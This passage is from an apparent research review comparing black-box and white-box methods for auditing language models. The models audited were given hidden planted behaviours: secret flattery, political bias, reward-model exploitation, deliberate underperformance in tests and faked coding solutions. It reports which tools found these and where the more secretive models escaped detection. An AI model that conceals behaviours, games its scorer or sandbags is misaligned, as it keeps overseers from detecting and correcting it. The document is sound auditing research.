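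The oracles identified the habit 41.1 per cent of the time in these models, but only 16.3 per cent in models that had learned it by imitating the first group's answers. The ranking of the seven training methods also changed from one habit to another. A white-box tool's success on one planted model is therefore a poor predictor of its success on another. Most of the best results also required comparing the model with its original version, and many real models have no suitable version to compare.

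### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison between access to a model's internals and access to its inputs and outputs alone. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that the model doesn't disclose when asked. The behaviours include always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Each behaviour appears in four versions, two trained on documents describing it and two on conversations demonstrating it. One version in each pair is more secretive than the other.

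An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, tried to identify the behaviour. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, so each overall figure averages 896 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success (per cent) |
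| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with a prompt writer | 58.0 |
| User sampling, with a prompt writer | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with a prompt writer | 51.6 |
| Any of these three without a prompt writer | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3 |

In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes what the user would say next. The prompt writer is a second language model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, runs them and returns the results.

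There were five white-box tools. Two were forms of *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it writes. One direction was meant to make the model honest, and the other imitated the effect of prefilling a confession. The remaining tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. Their average effect depended on the group of models:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Less secretive versions | More secretive versions |
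| --- | --- | --- |
| From documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| From conversations | +0.9 points | −3.8 points |

In the group where these tools helped, average success rose from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent. Honesty steering pulled the average down by doing 11 points worse than chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51 per cent. Text completion with the prompt writer reached 86.6 per cent on the same models. On the hardest group, the more secretive models that had learned from conversations, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

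Which tools helped the agent depended on the behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders showed features related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with text completion using the prompt writer. No white-box tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. In user sampling, that model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the less secretive versions.

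### What the AuditBench scores depend on

The black-box tools succeeded largely because of the prompt writer. Without it, the agent had the same access to the model but did no better than with chat alone. The agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The 22.5-point gain therefore reflects the value of writing and running many varied prompts as much as the value of any kind of access.

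The agent couldn't choose the prompts for the white-box tools. The autoencoders, the logit lens and the oracles read activations from 50 fixed, general prompts. A model that misbehaves only when discussing a particular law may have nothing unusual in its activations on such prompts. Anyone with the weights could use the prompt writer and read the activations on its prompts, but AuditBench gave the agent only one extra tool at a time, so its results don't show how well this combination would work.

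Not every black-box user can use prefilling, text completion or user sampling. These tools require control over the exact text the model receives, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Many commercial services insert those markers themselves, and Anthropic's current models reject prefilled answers. For someone with only an ordinary chat API, the relevant figure may be closer to 35.5 per cent than to 58.0 per cent.

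The way the behaviours were planted also favoured some tools. Text completion did best on models that had learned from documents, and that training had taught them to continue documents. On models that had learned from conversations, the gains were modest for the less secretive versions and mostly vanished for the more secretive ones. Fine-tuning can make white-box tools look better too, because it may leave clear traces in the activations. Nobody knows which of the four groups most resembles a model that has developed an unwanted behaviour by accident.

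Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, and the small differences between the top three tools may not mean much, since each tool's 896 runs cover the same 14 behaviours. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might write its own prompts and make better use of noisy white-box results. Haiku often missed relevant clues in the tools' output. For example, when a model faked solutions to impossible programming problems, autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but Haiku asked general questions about puzzles and code.

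AuditBench also tests something different from what the bank needs. The agent has to find out what a model tends to do, and it succeeds once it names the behaviour, whereas the bank already knows what the model did and wants to know why. An agent might discover that a model favours one country without finding which words in a particular prompt triggered this, or which activations carried it. So the scores show which tools help people notice a behaviour, but not whether white-box tools are worse at explaining a given output.

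A newer tool narrows the gap by using the weights differently. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained one small add-on that makes such models describe what they have learned. The add-on also works on new models fine-tuned from the same original. The AuditBench agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time with the add-on, against 53 per cent with the next-best tool. AuditBench's own results gave 58 per cent for the next-best tool, probably because Sheshadri and colleagues have since corrected and retrained some of the models, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

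The add-on also reports behaviours that aren't there. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on two models that deliberately underperformed in tests, and 33.0 per cent of its reports mentioned such behaviour. So did 15.8 per cent of its reports on other models, which had planted behaviours but did not underperform. Its reports are therefore suggestions to check with further queries. The add-on takes a great deal of training to prepare, but applying it to another model takes little compute.

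### Audits by people

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing this. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

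The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so the audit can't show how much white-box access contributed on its own. Searching the training data can reveal a planted objective without any examination of activations. Only one team was limited to queries, so the audit also can't separate the effect of access from differences in skill or luck. A better comparison would give several teams the weights without the data, and several others the data without the weights.

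More access doesn't guarantee success, either. Shenoy and colleagues describe another audit, in which the UK AI Security Institute tried ten detection methods, including black-box prompting, white-box classifiers and further training. None reliably identified the two underperforming models on which Shenoy and colleagues later tried their add-on.

### Biases in clinical models

Wang and colleagues also compared tools on a problem closer to the bank's. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to answer multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases, which were diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and giving low doses to Asian patients. Of these models, 163 showed their bias reliably enough to use in the comparison.

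An auditing agent saw ten of a model's answers and could then ask its own questions, with a limit of 15 turns. A judge scored the agent's description of the model's bias from 1 to 5. With queries alone, the agent did best on race and worst on age. The models' written reasoning may explain the difference. When a model chose the biased answer, its reasoning openly used the patient's race 79 per cent of the time, gender 44 per cent and age 9 per cent. Across models, the correlation between this rate and the agent's score with queries alone was 0.79.

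Some of that correlation may come from differences between the three biases, since race was high on both measures and age was low on both. A bias that models mention more often may also be easier to find for other reasons. Still, the result suggests that black-box audits succeed largely when the model's own output reveals the bias. Pando found the same pattern under more controlled conditions. Asking the model for its reasons was the best method when those reasons were true, but slightly worse than not asking when they were false.

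All three white-box tools that Wang and colleagues tried improved the scores for race, which was already the easiest bias to find, but honesty steering lowered the average score for age by 0.21. In one case, the question mentioned valproic acid, and the steered model brought up lithium, a different drug. The agent spent one of its runs investigating a supposed preference for lithium and never tested the patient's age.

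The black-box agent searched little, using only 3.4 of its 15 turns on average. Someone has to suspect that age matters before testing it, but the test is simple and requires no access to internals. One could send each of 50 medical cases twice, once with a young patient and once with an older one, for 100 queries in total. To qualify for the study, a model had to choose the aggressive treatment for at least 60 per cent of the young patients and at most 30 per cent of the older ones. At those rates, the test would yield about 30 aggressive answers for the young patients and 15 for the older ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance.
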